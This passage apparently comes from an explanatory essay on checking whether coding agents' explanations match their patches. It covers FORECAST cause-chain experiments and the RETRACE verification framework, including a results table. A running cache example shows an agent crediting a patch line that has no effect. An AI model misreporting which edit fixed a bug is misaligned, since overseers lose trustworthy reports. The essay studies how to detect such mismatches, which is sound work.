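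These samples include only solved tasks, and one researcher judged them all, but the full results are consistent with them. With Haiku, the resolve rate rose by 23.7 percentage points when the chain mentioned a file that the developers changed, and by 20.7 points when it didn't. With Qwen, the gains were 26.6 and 22.8 points.

The content of the diagnosis still mattered. When Smytzek and colleagues gave two of the agents a cause chain from a different bug in the same project, the agents resolved about as many tasks as with no diagnosis. They kept about a tenth of the gain when given only the locations from the right chain, and about 40% when given its entries in random order. The agents benefited mainly from the account of how the failing run differed from the passing ones, and much less from the list of places to look.

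Some of the gain probably comes from information in the tests. FORECAST uses the benchmark's own tests, which three of the five agents would otherwise never see. Giving one of those three the output of the failing tests, without a cause chain, produced 40% of the improvement.

None of this measures how well agents explain their own patches. But if agents can reach a working fix from an account that never mentions the faulty code, a working fix is poor evidence that the account behind it located the fault. Smytzek and colleagues did not test misleading diagnoses of the right bug, which would be closer to an agent crediting the wrong hunk.

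A cause chain is also weaker evidence than an ablation. Each entry is something that happened in failing runs and not in passing ones, but FORECAST does not change the program to test whether removing that difference would prevent the failure. Reverting a hunk does change the program, though only by undoing the agent's edits.

### Comparing the reasoning with the whole patch

Another approach is to check whether the agent's reasoning and its finished patch fit together. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, do this with a system called RETRACE, which works in three stages:

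1. A model reads the issue and the agent's trajectory, but not the patch, and writes out the evidence, the reasoning and the intended repair.
2. The model reads the patch and the parts of the trajectory that help interpret it, but not the issue, and describes the problem that the patch appears to solve.
3. The model compares that description with the real issue and labels the match as same, partial or different. It also checks whether the patch carries out the intended repair, and then either submits the patch or tells the agent what to revise.

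Hiding the issue in the second stage is sensible, because a model that has just read it is likely to interpret almost any related patch as a solution.

Li and colleagues compared RETRACE with Self-Refine, in which a model simply reviews the patch against the issue and suggests changes:

| Agent and model | Tasks | Resolved alone | With Self-Refine | With RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 500 | 281 | 274 | 316 |
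| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 500 | 379 | 370 | 397 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 120 | 45 | 64 | 68 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 120 | 75 | 77 | 84 |

RETRACE did best in every row, but each figure comes from a single run. In the third row, Self-Refine achieved most of the same improvement, so much of that gain may come from giving the agent a second chance. Li and colleagues report only how many tasks the agents resolved, not how often the model labelled a wrong patch as a match or a right one as a mismatch.

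RETRACE interprets all the edits in a patch together because some of them only update callers or preserve compatibility. This is reasonable for judging whether a patch addresses the issue, but it can hide which edit fixes the failure. In the cache example, the intended repair is to delete the old entry when a user's name changes, and a line in rename appears to do that. The patch also solves the reported problem, so a model could find that everything matches and submit the patch without noticing that the line has no effect.

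A careful model might spot that the cache uses text keys and the new line uses an integer. But it would have to do so by reading the code, and if it misunderstood the keys when it wrote the patch, it may misunderstand them again.

The check could even make this patch worse. RETRACE looks for changes that go beyond the intended repair, and the new cache lifetime in hunk B is an obvious candidate. If the model's feedback led the agent to restore the old lifetime and keep the line in rename, the patch would match the agent's explanation more closely, but the old name would reappear.
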